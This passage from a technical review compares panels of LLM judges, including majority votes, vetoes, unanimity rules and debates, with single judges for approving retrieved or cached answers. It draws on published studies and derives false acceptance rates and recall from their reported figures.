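Giving judges evidence can also introduce errors. With a reference, the majority's false acceptance rate for self-contradictory statements rose from 1.3% to 13.8%, though recall also rose from 55% to 100%. A reference can help judges spot a false fact, but it may not help them spot a flaw in a statement's logic. Similarly, a document showing that a stored answer is true does not show that the answer fits the query, so evidence helps a panel less when the stored answers have already been verified than when they are unchecked.

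### A more accurate judge or a more different one

A weak judge can have errors that overlap little with the others' simply because it makes many errors of its own. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, tested how to balance accuracy against overlap. They turned medical exam questions into yes-or-no questions about whether a proposed answer was correct, which resembles a judge's task, and compared three ways of choosing a panel from 12 models:

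- Taking the most accurate models gave a panel of five with an error rate of 17.0%. Four of the five came from OpenAI.
- Penalising any model whose verdicts resembled those already in the panel brought in weak models early, including one that was right only 66.8% of the time. The error rate levelled off at around 17.3%.
- Adding whichever model told the most about the correct verdict, given the votes already available, produced a panel of strong models from several developers. With five members, its error rate was 16.3%.

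The best model alone was wrong on about 16.9% of the questions in a typical run, so even the best panel improved on it by little more than half a percentage point while making five times as many calls. Turkmen and colleagues also used labelled examples to turn each pattern of votes into a verdict, so a simple majority vote might gain less.

They derive a limit on what such panels can achieve. Their model gives every judge the same accuracy α and a hidden score that falls below a cut-off when the judge errs. If the hidden scores of any two judges have correlation ρ, the error rate of an unlimited number of judges, combined in the best possible way, is

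Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average ρ on the medical questions was 0.55. At that level, judges that are each wrong 30% of the time could never get below about 24% together. The correlation ρ applies to the hidden scores and is not the same as φ, so the two numbers are not interchangeable.

The table shows the trade-off for a service that requires two judges to agree. It pairs the example judge, which has a recall of 0.90 and a false acceptance rate of 0.30, with each of three invented partners. For the equally accurate partner, φ is 0.6 on both right and wrong answers. The other two partners err independently of the example judge. In the last column, random vetoes bring every option down to the same recall.

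| Partner | Recall of the pair | False acceptance rate of the pair | False acceptance rate at a recall of 0.63 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Equally accurate, φ = 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Weaker (recall 0.80, false acceptance 0.50), φ = 0 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Much weaker (recall 0.70, false acceptance 0.60), φ = 0 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The weaker second judge is more useful than the equally accurate one because its errors are independent of the first judge's. The much weaker judge also makes independent errors, but it is less useful than either of the other two.

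An operator can make this comparison without calculating φ. Using labelled answers that the current judge approved, they can count what share of the wrong ones and of the right ones each candidate would reject. The equally accurate partner would reject 28% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones. The weaker partner would reject 50% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, and the much weaker partner would reject 40% and 30%. A candidate that rejects the same share of both does no better than rejecting answers at random, however accurate it is on its own.

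## Panels against single judges on retrieved answers

Studies of semantic caches have mostly tested one checker at a time. Singh and colleagues used a single LLM judge, and Xin and Abouelseoud used single smaller models. The most direct test of a panel on retrieved answers is *RAL2M*, in which five small models voted on whether a stored answer resolved a query. The majority vote was more accurate than the average judge on the panel but less accurate than the best one, and it approved almost as many wrong answers as the average judge.

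### How Hong and colleagues built the test

The store holds 10,020 verified question-answer pairs from five public collections, which cover general knowledge, web searches, COVID-19 research and questions posed by experts. Hong and colleagues generated 82,606 queries against these pairs. Half are matching queries, which reword a stored question. The other half are mismatched queries, which stay on the topic but change the intent, making the stored answer a hard negative. For the entry on the inventor of the first synthetic polymer, the matching query is "Who first engineered a polymer that was fully synthetic?" and the mismatched one asks about the first synthetic material.

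Two LLMs first classified each query as matching or not. Five human annotators, who had trained on 50 labelled examples, then cleaned and filtered the set. An embedding model fetched the closest stored pair for every query. Hong and colleagues set aside 30% of the queries, about 25,000, for testing.

Half the queries had a right answer in the store, and about 43% of the retrieved answers were right, so the retriever must have found the right answer for about 86% of the queries that had one. Roughly seven in eight wrong answers in the test were therefore deliberate hard negatives, and the rest were retrieval misses.

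With these hard negatives, approving answers by a plain similarity score was barely better than approving at random. A threshold of 0.85 approved 42% of the right answers and 38% of the wrong ones.

### What the judges and the panel approved

The judges were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, GLM-4-9B (ChatGLM) and Mistral 7B, with GPT-5 as a single large model for comparison. Hong and colleagues do not report recall, but it follows from precision P and F1:

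recall = F1 · P / (2P − F1)

For the majority vote, this gives 0.611 × 0.526 / (1.052 − 0.611), or 73%. Recall for the average judge comes out at 64%.

| Method | Accuracy | Recall (derived) | False acceptance rate | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the five judges | 55.5% | 64% | 50.6% | 0.486 |
| GPT-5 alone | 55.7% | 78% | 61.3% | 0.489 |
| Majority of five | 60.2% | 73% | 49.2% | 0.526 |
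| Weighted vote, fixed weights | 59.6% | 61% | 41.1% | 0.525 |
| Debate | 59.7% | 7% | 1.1% | 0.838 |

Accuracy is a poor guide here, because a system that rejected every answer would score 57%, more than GPT-5.

The majority vote was about five points more accurate than the average judge, but its false acceptance rate was only 1.4 points lower. Nearly all the improvement came from approving more right answers. The vote still did better than picking one of the five judges at random for each query, and better than GPT-5. If some of GPT-5's approvals were rejected at random to lower its recall to 73%, it would still approve 57% of the wrong answers, compared with 49% for the five small models.

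The weighted vote has a false acceptance rate eight points lower than the majority vote's, but its precision is the same. An operator could get the same result by discarding one in six of the majority vote's approvals at random.

In the debate, Qwen wrote one sentence arguing that the stored answer suited the query and one arguing that it didn't, and Llama read both and decided. Of every 1,000 queries, this procedure approved about 31 right answers and 6 wrong ones, and it rejected nearly 400 right answers. One likely cause of these rejections is that Qwen's instructions concentrated on finding mismatches and gaps, so Llama always received an objection.

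None of these methods would suit a bank facing queries like these. Serving the approved answers does less harm than sending every user to the fallback only if a wrong approval is less than P / (1 − P) times as harmful as a wrong rejection, where P is the share of approved answers that are correct. That limit is 1.1 for the majority vote and 5.2 for the debate. Hong and colleagues got much better results from a trained model that weighs the votes.

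### The majority against the best judge

Hong and colleagues conclude that panels generally outperform single models, but they compare the panels with the average judge and GPT-5. In their own results, Qwen alone was right 63.9% of the time and Llama 61.5%, both better than the majority vote's 60.2%. When the judges also received supporting documents, Llama, Qwen and Gemma all beat that figure.

They do not give each judge's false acceptance rate, but their data on agreement make an estimate possible. For every pair of judges, they report the correlation r between the verdicts and Cohen's κ. The two measures differ only when one judge approves more often than the other:

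κ / r = 2√(uv) / (u + v)

Here u and v are the two judges' odds of approving, meaning the share of answers approved divided by the share rejected. For Qwen and Mistral, r is 0.041 and κ is 0.004, which requires Mistral's odds of approving to be several hundred times Qwen's. The ten pairs give consistent ratios. Combined with the average approval rate and each judge's accuracy without documents, they give these estimates:

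| Judge | Accuracy | Share of answers approved | Recall | False acceptance rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 63.9% | 28% | 40% | 18% |
| Llama | 61.5% | 28% | 37% | 20% |
| Gemma | 58.6% | 48% | 57% | 40% |
| ChatGLM | 48.9% | 79% | 83% | 76% |
| Mistral | 42.9% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Using the accuracy figures with documents changes the estimates by about three points at most.

Whether the majority beats Qwen depends on how much recall the service needs. Randomly rejecting some of the majority's approvals to match Qwen's recall of 40% would leave the majority approving 27% of the wrong answers, compared with Qwen's 18%. Randomly approving some of Qwen's rejections to match the majority's recall of 73% would leave Qwen approving about 63% of the wrong answers, compared with the majority's 49%. A service whose priority is avoiding wrong approvals would have done better with Qwen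 alone, using a fifth of the judge calls.

The correlations between verdicts ranged from 0.30 to 0.51 among the other four judges, but did not exceed 0.10 for any pair that included Mistral. Mistral's correlations are low because it approves almost everything, so its verdicts cannot vary much with those of the other judges. They therefore don't suggest that Mistral would add new information to a panel, as low correlations usually would.

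Among the other judges, the correlations mostly reflect shared mistakes. The correlation between Qwen's and Gemma's verdicts was 0.51. The estimates above imply that it would have been about 0.04 if the two agreed only because both could partly tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Why the third judge doubled the wrong approvals

Hong and colleagues also added the judges one at a time in random order and took a majority vote at each panel size. Recall in the table is again derived. The last column shows what the panel needs if one member approves everything and a tie counts as a rejection.

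| Judges | Accuracy | False acceptance rate | Recall (derived) | Approvals needed from the other judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 58.6% | 42.0% | 59% | 1 of 1 |
| 3 | 48.4% | 87.2% | 96% | 1 of 2 |
| 4 | 60.9% | 41.8% | 65% | 2 of 3 |
| 5 | 60.2% | 49.2% | 73% | 2 of 4 |

Hong and colleagues attribute the jump at three judges to growing disagreement among the models. A simpler explanation is that Mistral was already on the panel. When Mistral votes yes, a three-judge panel needs only one more approval for a majority. With a fourth judge, it needs two more from the remaining three, and the false acceptance rate falls by half.

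The order in which the judges joined the panel is not reported, but the two-judge panel's accuracy was 58.6%, the same as Gemma's alone, as would happen if the first two judges were Gemma and Mistral. An operator can avoid this problem by checking what share of answers each judge approves before counting its vote.

At least one of the five judges was right on 98.5% of the items. Even if the other 1.5% were all wrong answers that every judge approved, a panel that required unanimous approval would have accepted at most 2.6% of the wrong answers.

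Hong and colleagues did not report results for a unanimity rule. Such a rule's recall could not have exceeded that of the strictest judge, about 37%, and may have been far lower. But even at 10% recall, it would have approved fewer wrong answers than a majority vote with random vetoes, which would approve about 7% of them at that recall.

### A test in Chinese financial services

Hong and colleagues ran a second test, closer to real use, on a private Chinese store of over 50,000 question-answer pairs about insurance, claims and financial advice, which 14 financial experts had verified. Experts also labelled the retrieved answers for 2,000 realistic customer queries. DeepSeek-v2 and Baichuan-7B replaced Llama and Gemma on the panel because they handle Chinese better.

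| Method | Accuracy | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity threshold of 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Single LLM judge | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Majority of five | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The panel's majority vote beat the single judge by two or three points on each measure, but a plain similarity threshold beat both without any LLM calls. Hong and colleagues note that some of the queries were only loosely related to the stored question and so easier to tell apart, which may explain why the threshold did so well.

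The published figures for this test don't include a false acceptance rate or allow a reliable estimate of one. The single judge's scores imply that about 38% of the retrieved answers were right, while the threshold's scores imply about 48%. These percentages should match if both methods were tested on the same 2,000 queries and F1 has its usual definition.

### How far the result carries

The English benchmark contains far more hard negatives than most services will receive. Ordinary traffic also includes obvious mismatches, so both single judges and panels will probably have lower false acceptance rates in use. The benchmark cannot show whether the gap between them would grow or shrink.

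The judges are also small and were already old when the study appeared. GPT-5's poor score suggests that size alone does not solve the problem, but Hong and colleagues tested no panel of large models. Newer models may be better at spotting a changed intent, which would leave a panel fewer errors to correct.

All the judges used the same prompt, which Hong and colleagues had tuned with a different model, GPT-4o-mini. Mistral, which approved 99% of answers, may have misunderstood the task, and another wording might have fixed this. The majority result therefore depends partly on a faulty judge that an operator would have replaced. Without Mistral, a majority of the other four would probably have approved fewer wrong answers, because three of them would have had to approve an answer instead of two.

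The panel-size result comes from a single random ordering of the judges. If Qwen, Llama and Gemma had been the first three, the false acceptance rate for a panel of three could not have been anywhere near 87%.

Replacing the faulty judge would not remove the leniency that judges share, which Yu and colleagues describe as a system-wide bias rather than random error. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) reports a similar problem when LLMs screen research papers for literature reviews. The models agreed closely on which papers to include (0.864 on AC1, a chance-corrected scale on which 1 is perfect agreement) but were often wrong, so there was little to gain from combining them. The paper also cites earlier work in which including a paper if any one model approved it raised recall and lowered precision.

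### Panels that grade retrieved passages

Search researchers tried panels before Hong and colleagues did, on the related task of grading passages. *JudgeBlender* (Rahmani, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2024) tested two panels of small models on 4,423 graded passages from the 2023 round of TREC. One panel used Llama 3 8B with three different prompts. The other used Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with its own prompt. Each panel took the most common grade on a scale from 0 to 3 and averaged the grades if there was a tie.

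The rates below come from their published counts, with a grade of 2 or 3 treated as approval. Grade 1 again corresponds roughly to hard negatives. The first row is Farzi and Dietz's criteria-based judge.

| Judge or panel | Recall | False acceptance rate | Among grade 1 passages | Among grade 0 passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, criteria prompt | 87% | 50% | 65% | 41% |
| GPT-4o, asked to explain its grade | 41% | 9% | 16% | 5% |
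| Panel of three prompts | 72% | 27% | 40% | 19% |
| Panel of three models | 72% | 27% | 40% | 19% |

GPT-4o had the lowest false acceptance rate, but it rejected most of the relevant passages. Loosening its cut-off to approve grade 1 as well raises its recall to 77% and its false acceptance rate to 33%. For a fairer comparison, switching randomly between the strict and loose cut-offs can match the panels' recall of 72%, which gives GPT-4o a false acceptance rate of about 30%. The three small models together were therefore slightly better than GPT-4o at equal recall.

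The same method, applied to the Llama judge in the first row, gives about 41% at a recall of 72%, well above the panels' 27%. Most of that difference seems to come from the prompt. With another prompt, which first asks whether the passage is relevant at all and then asks for a grade, Llama alone reached a κ of 0.245 with the human grades. The three-model panel that included it reached 0.255, a gain of only 0.01 for three times as many calls. Rahmani and colleagues do not give yes-or-no counts for Llama with this prompt, so this comparison relies on κ.

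The panel of three prompts had almost the same error rates as the panel of three models, so using models from different companies did little more to prevent wrong approvals on this task.

### Two copies of one model that argue

A later system, described in *Completing Missing Annotation* (Ban, Choi and colleagues, 2026), had much more success with only one model. It used two copies of Llama 3.3 70B to judge whether a retrieved passage supported a known correct answer to a query. One copy started from the position that the passage was relevant, and the other from the position that it was not. Each criticised the other's position, picked out evidence from the passage and gave a verdict. If the verdicts differed, both read the arguments and judged the passage again. After two rounds, a person or another LLM call settled any remaining disagreement.

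They compared this with a single call to the same model on 700 passages that experts had labelled.

| Method | Recall | False acceptance rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single judge | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| One round, LLM settles disagreements | 97.2% | 17.1% |
| Two rounds, LLM settles disagreements | 96.7% | 10.0% |
| Three rounds, LLM settles disagreements | 95.7% | 9.2% |

Recall hardly changed, so rejecting more passages does not fully explain the lower false acceptance rate. When people settled the disagreements, they reviewed 3.5% of the cases. On the remaining cases, the two copies approved 8.1% of the irrelevant passages and had a recall of 98.4%.

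About four fifths of the improvement from two rounds appeared after the first, when each copy had seen only the other's opening position and none of its reasons. The opposing starting points and the search for evidence therefore seem to matter more than the exchange of arguments. The single judge gave its label directly. Having it quote evidence for and against first, in the same call, might provide some of the same benefit, but Ban and colleagues did not test that.

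Adding debaters made agreement on relevant passages less likely and slightly reduced accuracy. Mixing model families also reduced accuracy, because the models differed in ability.

The debate in *RAL2M*, by contrast, rejected almost everything. Ban and colleagues used a much larger model, let both sides change their minds and required them to agree. They also gave the debaters the correct answers, which a live service does not have for a new query. Their result is a good reason to try opposed judges on stored answers, but the 10% rate is unlikely to hold there.

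### Filters in front of a generator

Some RAG systems use judges to remove bad passages before a model writes its reply. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MAIN-RAG*, describe their filter as the work of several agents that reach a consensus, but only one of the three agents judges. The first agent drafts an answer from each passage. The second decides whether the passage supports the query and the draft, and the third writes the final reply from the passages that remain. The judge's score for a passage is

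log p(yes) − log p(no)

and the filter keeps passages that score at least the average for that query.

With Llama 3 8B in all three roles, filtering raised answer accuracy from 73.1% to 74.1% on trivia questions and from 61.8% to 64.0% on questions about obscure subjects. Chang and colleagues do not report how many irrelevant passages passed the filter.

Their cut-off, the average score, would not work for a service that returns stored text, because at least one passage always scores at or above the average and gets through, even when every passage is wrong. If the retriever returns only one candidate, that candidate's score is the average, so the filter always approves it. The score itself is more useful because an operator can compare it with a fixed cut-off and raise that cut-off to make a single judge stricter.

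*A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more judging improves such filters. The study kept the questions, candidate passages and answering model fixed and changed only how an LLM scored the passages. The table gives answer accuracy for Mistral 7B when three passages fit in the prompt. One set of questions has conflicting web pages, and the other mixes people or things that share a name.

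| Scoring of N passages | Judge calls | Conflicting pages | Shared names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 56.1% | 16.4% |
| One relevance judgment each | N | 63.7% | 19.2% |
| Three relevance judgments each, averaged | 3N | 62.4% | 18.4% |
| Relevance, consistency and conflict roles | 2N + 1 | 65.8% | 18.6% |

Judging each passage once gave most of the benefit, and none of the methods that required more computation was reliably better. Adding extra roles gave the best results on the conflicting pages, but the difference from a single judgment was within the margin of error.

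The result was similar when Lee and colleagues added passages written to support a plausible wrong answer, which are close to hard negatives. Accuracy was 41.6% without a filter, 51.4% with one judgment of each passage's quality and 51.0% with three. On at least two thirds of the questions in the first two sets, the answering model received the same passages whether the filter used one judgment or the average of three.

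These comparisons used the same model for every call, so they are evidence against asking one judge repeatedly, but they don't test adding a different judge. They also measure the final answer rather than the approvals. A wrong approval may not affect the final answer, because a model that writes its own reply can ignore one bad passage among three.

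## Majority, unanimity and veto in other checking tasks

Most experiments with panels use answers that a model has just written, such as a database query or a comment on a student's program. In these tests, rules that let a few judges block an answer rejected more wrong answers but also more right ones. Majority votes were usually about as good as the best judge on the panel. The main exception is a study by Badshah and Sajjad, in which the judges often disagreed.

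How far these results apply to retrieved answers depends mostly on whether the judges had a correct answer to compare with. The judges of database queries and program comments had none, much like a judge of retrieved answers. The judges in the majority-vote studies below had one, which makes the task easier.

### Unanimity on database queries

Ullah and Serwadda had 15 open models write database queries in SQL and kept the best six as judges. Each of the six had written one query for each of 82 requests about an online shop's data, which gave 492 queries to check. The researchers ran every query on ten databases with different contents and labelled it correct only if its results matched those of a human-written query on all ten. The judges saw the request, the structure of the database and the query. The study covers all 63 possible committees of one to six judges, and a committee approved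 a query only if every member did.

Some single judges approved nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Others were stricter and rejected many correct queries. The highest Youden's J for a single judge was just under 0.4. The best pairs and triples did slightly better, with a recall just under 100% and a false acceptance rate below about 60%. Nearly every committee of four or five judges had a low false acceptance rate, but recall fell too.

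Under unanimity, adding judges could not raise either rate. The small rise in J suggests that the second and third judges blocked a larger share of the wrong queries than of the right ones. But part of that rise may be luck. There were 6 single judges, 15 pairs and 20 triples, and the best of 20 tends to look better than the best of 6 on the same data.

Chance could greatly affect the measured false acceptance rates because few of the queries were wrong. Five of the six models answered almost all the requests correctly. If 50 of the 492 queries were wrong, for example, a measured false acceptance rate of 60% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 72%.

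The choice of judges mattered as well as their number. Committees that included OpenAI's two gpt-oss models were often among the best for their size, while those with gemma3:27b or codellama:34b tended to be among the worst. The results also depended on which model wrote the query. The larger gpt-oss model had a J above 0.8 on codellama:34b's queries but just under 0.4 across all six models' queries, so it must have done much worse on some of the other models' queries. Perhaps models that write better queries make fewer mistakes but ones that are harder to spot, just as a better retriever may leave fewer but harder wrong answers.

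Ullah and Serwadda recommend a small unanimous panel of strong models over a single judge. However, they did not compare the two at equal recall, and they did not test a majority vote or a single judge with stricter instructions. Their results therefore support unanimity as a way to make judging stricter, but do not show that it is the best one.

Checking SQL is probably the task in this section most like checking retrieved answers. A wrong query is often much like a hard negative, because it runs without errors but answers a slightly different question, such as how many orders there were when the user asked how many customers had ordered. A service could expect the same trade-off from a unanimous panel, but the size of the gain would depend on its judges and answers.

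### A four-vote veto on feedback for student programs

Jain and colleagues tested larger panels. Fourteen LLMs wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same 14 then judged every piece of feedback. People labelled the feedback from six of the LLMs, 5,973 items in all, of which 453 were invalid. About four fifths of the invalid items made an incorrect suggestion, and the rest referred to code that was not in the student's program.

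Most of the judges approved more than 75% of the invalid feedback, even though their prompt included instructions to find the student's mistakes, compare them with the proposed fix and write an analysis before giving each verdict.

The table compares three voting rules with what 14 independent judges would do if each approved 75% of the invalid feedback.

| Rule | Invalid feedback approved | Expected with independent judges |
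| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority (8 of 14) | 80.8% | 96% |
| Veto by any four judges | 69.1% | 52% |
| Approval by all 14 | at most 26% | 2% |

Majority voting rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, no better than a typical single judge. Equally lenient judges with independent errors would have done even worse under this rule. The overlap in errors did hurt the stricter rules, because all 14 judges approved the same 26% of invalid items, and no voting rule can reject an item that every judge approves.

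The four-vote veto rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback and kept a recall of 95.5%. This is a clear improvement on the majority vote, but Gemini 2.5 Pro alone rejected 53.5%, with a recall of 83.8%. Which of the two is better depends on how much recall the operator needs:

- At a recall of 95.5%, the veto panel approves 69% of the invalid feedback. Gemini would approve about 85% if the operator raised its recall to that level by approving some of its rejections at random.
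- At a recall of 83.8%, Gemini approves 46.5%. The veto panel would approve about 61% if random vetoes lowered its recall to that level.

A two-vote or three-vote veto might do better than random vetoes and narrow the second gap. But a service whose main priority is avoiding wrong approvals could start with the one strict judge and make 13 fewer calls per answer.

A stricter rule, requiring all 14 judges to approve, would accept only about 58% of the valid items. It would still approve somewhat fewer invalid items than Gemini with random vetoes, which would approve about 32% of them at the same recall.

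Choosing the veto threshold also requires labelled data. Jain and colleagues chose four votes because that gave the most accurate estimates on their labelled items, and another task could need a different number. They then fit a regression that corrects for each judge's leniency, but it estimates what share of a model's feedback is valid and does not accept or reject single items.

A veto looks more useful when wrong answers are common. About 75 of every 1,000 pieces of feedback were invalid, so the four-vote veto would reject 23 invalid pieces and 42 valid ones. If a retriever were right only 40% of the time, a veto with the same rejection rates would reject 185 wrong answers and 18 right ones per 1,000.

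### Why so many votes were missing

About 9.7% of the verdicts in Jain and colleagues' study were unusable at first. Each judge had to return a structured list that repeated every piece of feedback and its line number along with the verdict. Judges sometimes changed the wording, wrote "line 3" where the program expected "3", or made up labels such as "partially valid". Jain and colleagues recovered many of these verdicts by matching feedback with similar wording and standardising the labels.

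Missing votes counted against an item under the majority rule but not under the veto. For example, an item with nine approvals, three rejections and two missing votes would pass under both rules. If two of the approving judges had also failed to answer, the item would fail under the majority rule, which required eight approvals, but still pass under the veto, which required four rejections to block it.

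A judge of retrieved answers has to return only one yes or no, so it should lose far fewer votes.

The judges' leniency may not carry over fully to judging verified answers either. Jain and colleagues counted feedback as valid even if it was redundant, such as an explanation of what the code did, so their judges mainly had to find false statements. A judge of verified answers has to reject true statements that do not answer the query, and a model that is poor at one task may be better at the other.

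### Majority votes with the correct answer supplied

Laddha and colleagues took the five most accurate of their 16 small judges, formed all ten possible panels of three, and had each panel vote on 64,824 answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions.

| Judge or panel | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Best panel (Phi-4, Qwen3-14B, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus) | 89.61% |
| Phi-4 alone | 89.55% |
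| Qwen3-14B alone | 89.51% |
| Worst panel (Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, Phi-4-Reasoning) | 88.82% |

The best panel gave about 39 more correct verdicts than Phi-4 alone but made three times as many calls. Only three of the ten panels beat Phi-4. The three lowest-scoring panels were the ones with both Phi-4-Reasoning and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. These are two versions of one model, and they could outvote the third judge whenever they made the same mistake.

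Three judges that are each 89% accurate would reach about 97% by majority vote if their errors were independent, but Laddha and colleagues conclude that the top judges share most of their mistakes. They add that choosing judges with different mistakes would require knowing which judge errs on which item, which is not known in deployment. An operator with a labelled sample would have this information for that sample.

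Some of the shared mistakes may be errors in the labels. A program decided whether each answer was correct by extracting the final answer and comparing it with the reference. On the HellaSwag questions, six judges with between 4 and 14 billion parameters all scored between 79.2% and 79.7% when they reasoned first. It would be odd for such different models to reach almost the same limit when they could see the correct answer. If the program mislabelled some items, neither a panel nor a better judge could score well on those.

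Accuracy also does not distinguish the panels' wrong approvals from their wrong rejections. For three of the top judges, about 60% to 65% of mistakes were wrong approvals. Phi-4 misjudged 10.45% of all answers, so wrong approvals were between 6% and 7% of its verdicts. If a quarter of the answers were wrong, its false acceptance rate would be about 26%. A panel with the same accuracy could have a higher or lower rate, so the study does not show whether majority voting reduced wrong approvals.

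### The small panel that beat GPT-4

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. Their method, PoLL ("panel of LLM evaluators"), combined Command R from Cohere, the AI company where they work, with Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Later papers tend to describe the result as a win over one large model. *Who judges the judges?* (2026), for instance, compares PoLL with "a single large judge", which was GPT-4. Verga and colleagues also tested each panel member alone, and the panel's lead over them was much smaller than its lead over GPT-4.

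The judges decided whether a model's answer to a question contained the reference answer. The table gives each judge's agreement with people (Cohen's κ) on three sets of questions.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
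| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on every set. It beat its best member by 0.014 on the first set and 0.004 on the second, and lost to Haiku by 0.006 on the third. Each set had between 316 and 784 labelled answers, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. On two further sets of harder questions, where GPT-4 did not serve as a judge, the panel was again slightly behind its best member, which was Haiku on one (0.898 against 0.896) and Command R on the other (0.886 against 0.871).

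The panel was useful mainly because it did well on all five sets. Haiku was the best member on three sets and Command R on the other two, so an operator with no labelled data could not have known which to choose. An operator with a labelled sample could use only the best judge and make a third as many calls.

GPT-4's poor result on Natural Questions came partly from the prompt. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was using outside knowledge when it only had to compare two texts, so they told it not to overthink the task or worry about real-world facts. These instructions and some smaller changes raised its κ from 0.627 to 0.725. The same prompt lowered GPT-3.5's κ to 0.509 and the panel's to 0.699, which put GPT-4 ahead of the panel but behind Haiku, at 0.757. With the best prompt for each, the panel scored highest at 0.763, followed by Haiku at 0.757 and GPT-4 at 0.725.

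GPT-3.5's collapse under the new prompt shows how one faulty judge can spoil a small panel, as Mistral did in *RAL2M*. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky prove that a single corrupted judge can bias the usual way of pooling scores without limit, and they propose a more robust method. Averaged scores are most at risk, because one extreme value can move the result as far as the scale allows. A faulty judge has only one vote in a yes-or-no decision, but in a panel of three that is often enough to decide the outcome.

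Verga and colleagues call their voting rule for yes-or-no verdicts "max voting". They seem to mean the most common verdict, since they explain that they averaged scores on a five-point scale because three judges often produced no clear majority. Read literally, the name would describe a rule that approves an answer if any judge does.

Verga and colleagues calculated that their panel cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 at the prices of the time. The saving came from using cheap models, and using only one of them would have saved more.

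PoLL's result applies only weakly to retrieved answers. Verga and colleagues describe the task as essentially fuzzy string matching, and GPT-4's habit of using outside knowledge could help a judge that has no reference answer. They also report agreement, not error rates, so it is unclear whether the panel approved fewer wrong answers than GPT-4 or mainly rejected fewer right ones.

### A third judge for disagreements

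Badshah and Sajjad found the largest benefit from a majority. Their panel was Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, with GPT-3.5 added when those two disagreed. They tested it on five models' answers to 300 questions from each of five datasets, and compared its verdicts with the majority view of three graduate students. The table shows κ on four of the datasets, averaged over the answers of four models.

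| Dataset | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-3.5 | Majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AmbigQA | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Natural Questions | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| TriviaQA | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.77 |

The majority vote beat every panel member in all 16 combinations of dataset and answering model. It also beat two judges outside the panel, DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral 8x7B. On FreshQA, a set of questions about recent events, the majority vote had an average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers) of 0.89, compared with 0.77 for the best member.

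This is probably because these judges made different kinds of mistakes. Mistral sometimes ignored the reference and invented a justification. For example, it rejected a correct answer that named Hermann Müller as the German foreign minister who signed the Treaty of Versailles, wrongly naming Gustav Stresemann instead. GPT-3.5 more often rejected correct answers because their wording or level of detail differed from the reference. If only one of the three judges makes a mistake, the other two outvote it.

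The single judges also had a lot of room to improve. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so their error rates add up to at least their rate of disagreement. Llama and Mistral disagreed on up to 44.3% of the FreshQA answers, so at least one of them had an error rate of 22% or more. Badshah and Sajjad deliberately used a short prompt without examples. In Verga and colleagues' test, adding examples raised GPT-4's κ from 0.518 to 0.627, so a better prompt might have achieved some of the panel's improvement with a single judge.

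Some of the wrong approvals on FreshQA also matter for a cache. Asked when the New England Patriots last played the Miami Dolphins, a model gave a date in January 2023. The reference answer was November 2024, but the judge approved the model's answer with the false explanation that the dates matched. A judge of cached replies has no reference answer to show that a reply is out of date, so it will probably miss more of these errors. A panel cannot correct them if all its members have the same outdated knowledge.

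The panel leaned towards approval in only some tests. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) had the same three judges vote on every answer to 100 questions from each of three datasets. For all nine combinations of dataset and answering model, the panel approved no more answers than the human majority did, so it made at least as many wrong rejections as wrong approvals. The largest gap was on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, where people accepted 55% of Llama's answers and the panel accepted 48%. The reference answers may explain this, since a judge can mark an answer down for any difference from the reference.

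Low confidence, like disagreement, can be a signal to call another judge. *Who judges the judges?* describes a method by Jung and colleagues (2025) that starts with a cheap judge and moves to a stronger one when the first has low confidence in its verdict. Most answers need only one call, but the method works only if a judge is less confident when it is wrong. The relevance judges that Yu and colleagues tested were almost as confident in their wrong verdicts as in their right ones. A second judge is a better check on such models, provided it does not share their errors.

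### Debate instead of a vote

In Laddha and colleagues' debates, three judges first gave independent verdicts. If they disagreed, they criticised each other's reasoning and revised their verdicts for up to five rounds. A majority vote settled any remaining disagreement.

| Debaters | Accuracy of the debate | Strongest debater alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three copies of Qwen3-4B | 87.04% | 87.81% |
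| Three copies of Phi-4-mini | 86.92% | 87.61% |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B | 84.52% | 87.81% |

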